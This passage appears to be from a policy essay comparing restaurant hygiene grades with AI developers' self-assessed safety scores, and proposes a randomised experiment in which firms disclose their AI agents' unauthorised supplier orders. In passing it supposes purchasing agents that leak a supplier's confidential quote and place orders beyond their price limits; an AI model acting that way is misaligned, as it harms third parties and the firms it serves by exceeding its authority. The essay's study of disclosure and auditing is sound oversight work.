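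Scores can also improve when conduct does not. An inspector who finds a kitchen worth 89 points may award 90, enough for an A, to avoid an argument. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), reported that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. AI developers have even more room to inflate their scores, since they choose their own thresholds and usually run their own tests.

Other features of the restaurant scheme apply less well to AI. A diner can compare the grades in two restaurant windows in a few seconds, and the person who reads the grade is the one who might get ill. Few customers will read a developer's safety framework before choosing a purchasing agent, and a supplier whose confidential quote the agent leaks did not choose the agent. Hospitals also count cases of food poisoning whether or not restaurants report them, while much of the evidence about AI incidents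 is in the developer's own logs.

There are too few frontier developers for a convincing experiment, but many firms use agents. A government could require 2,000 of these firms to keep activity logs, then make a random 1,000 report unauthorised orders to their suppliers a year before the rest. If the first group's logs showed fewer such orders than the second group's by the end of that year, disclosure would be the likely reason. The firms could keep their price limits secret as long as an auditor counted the orders.
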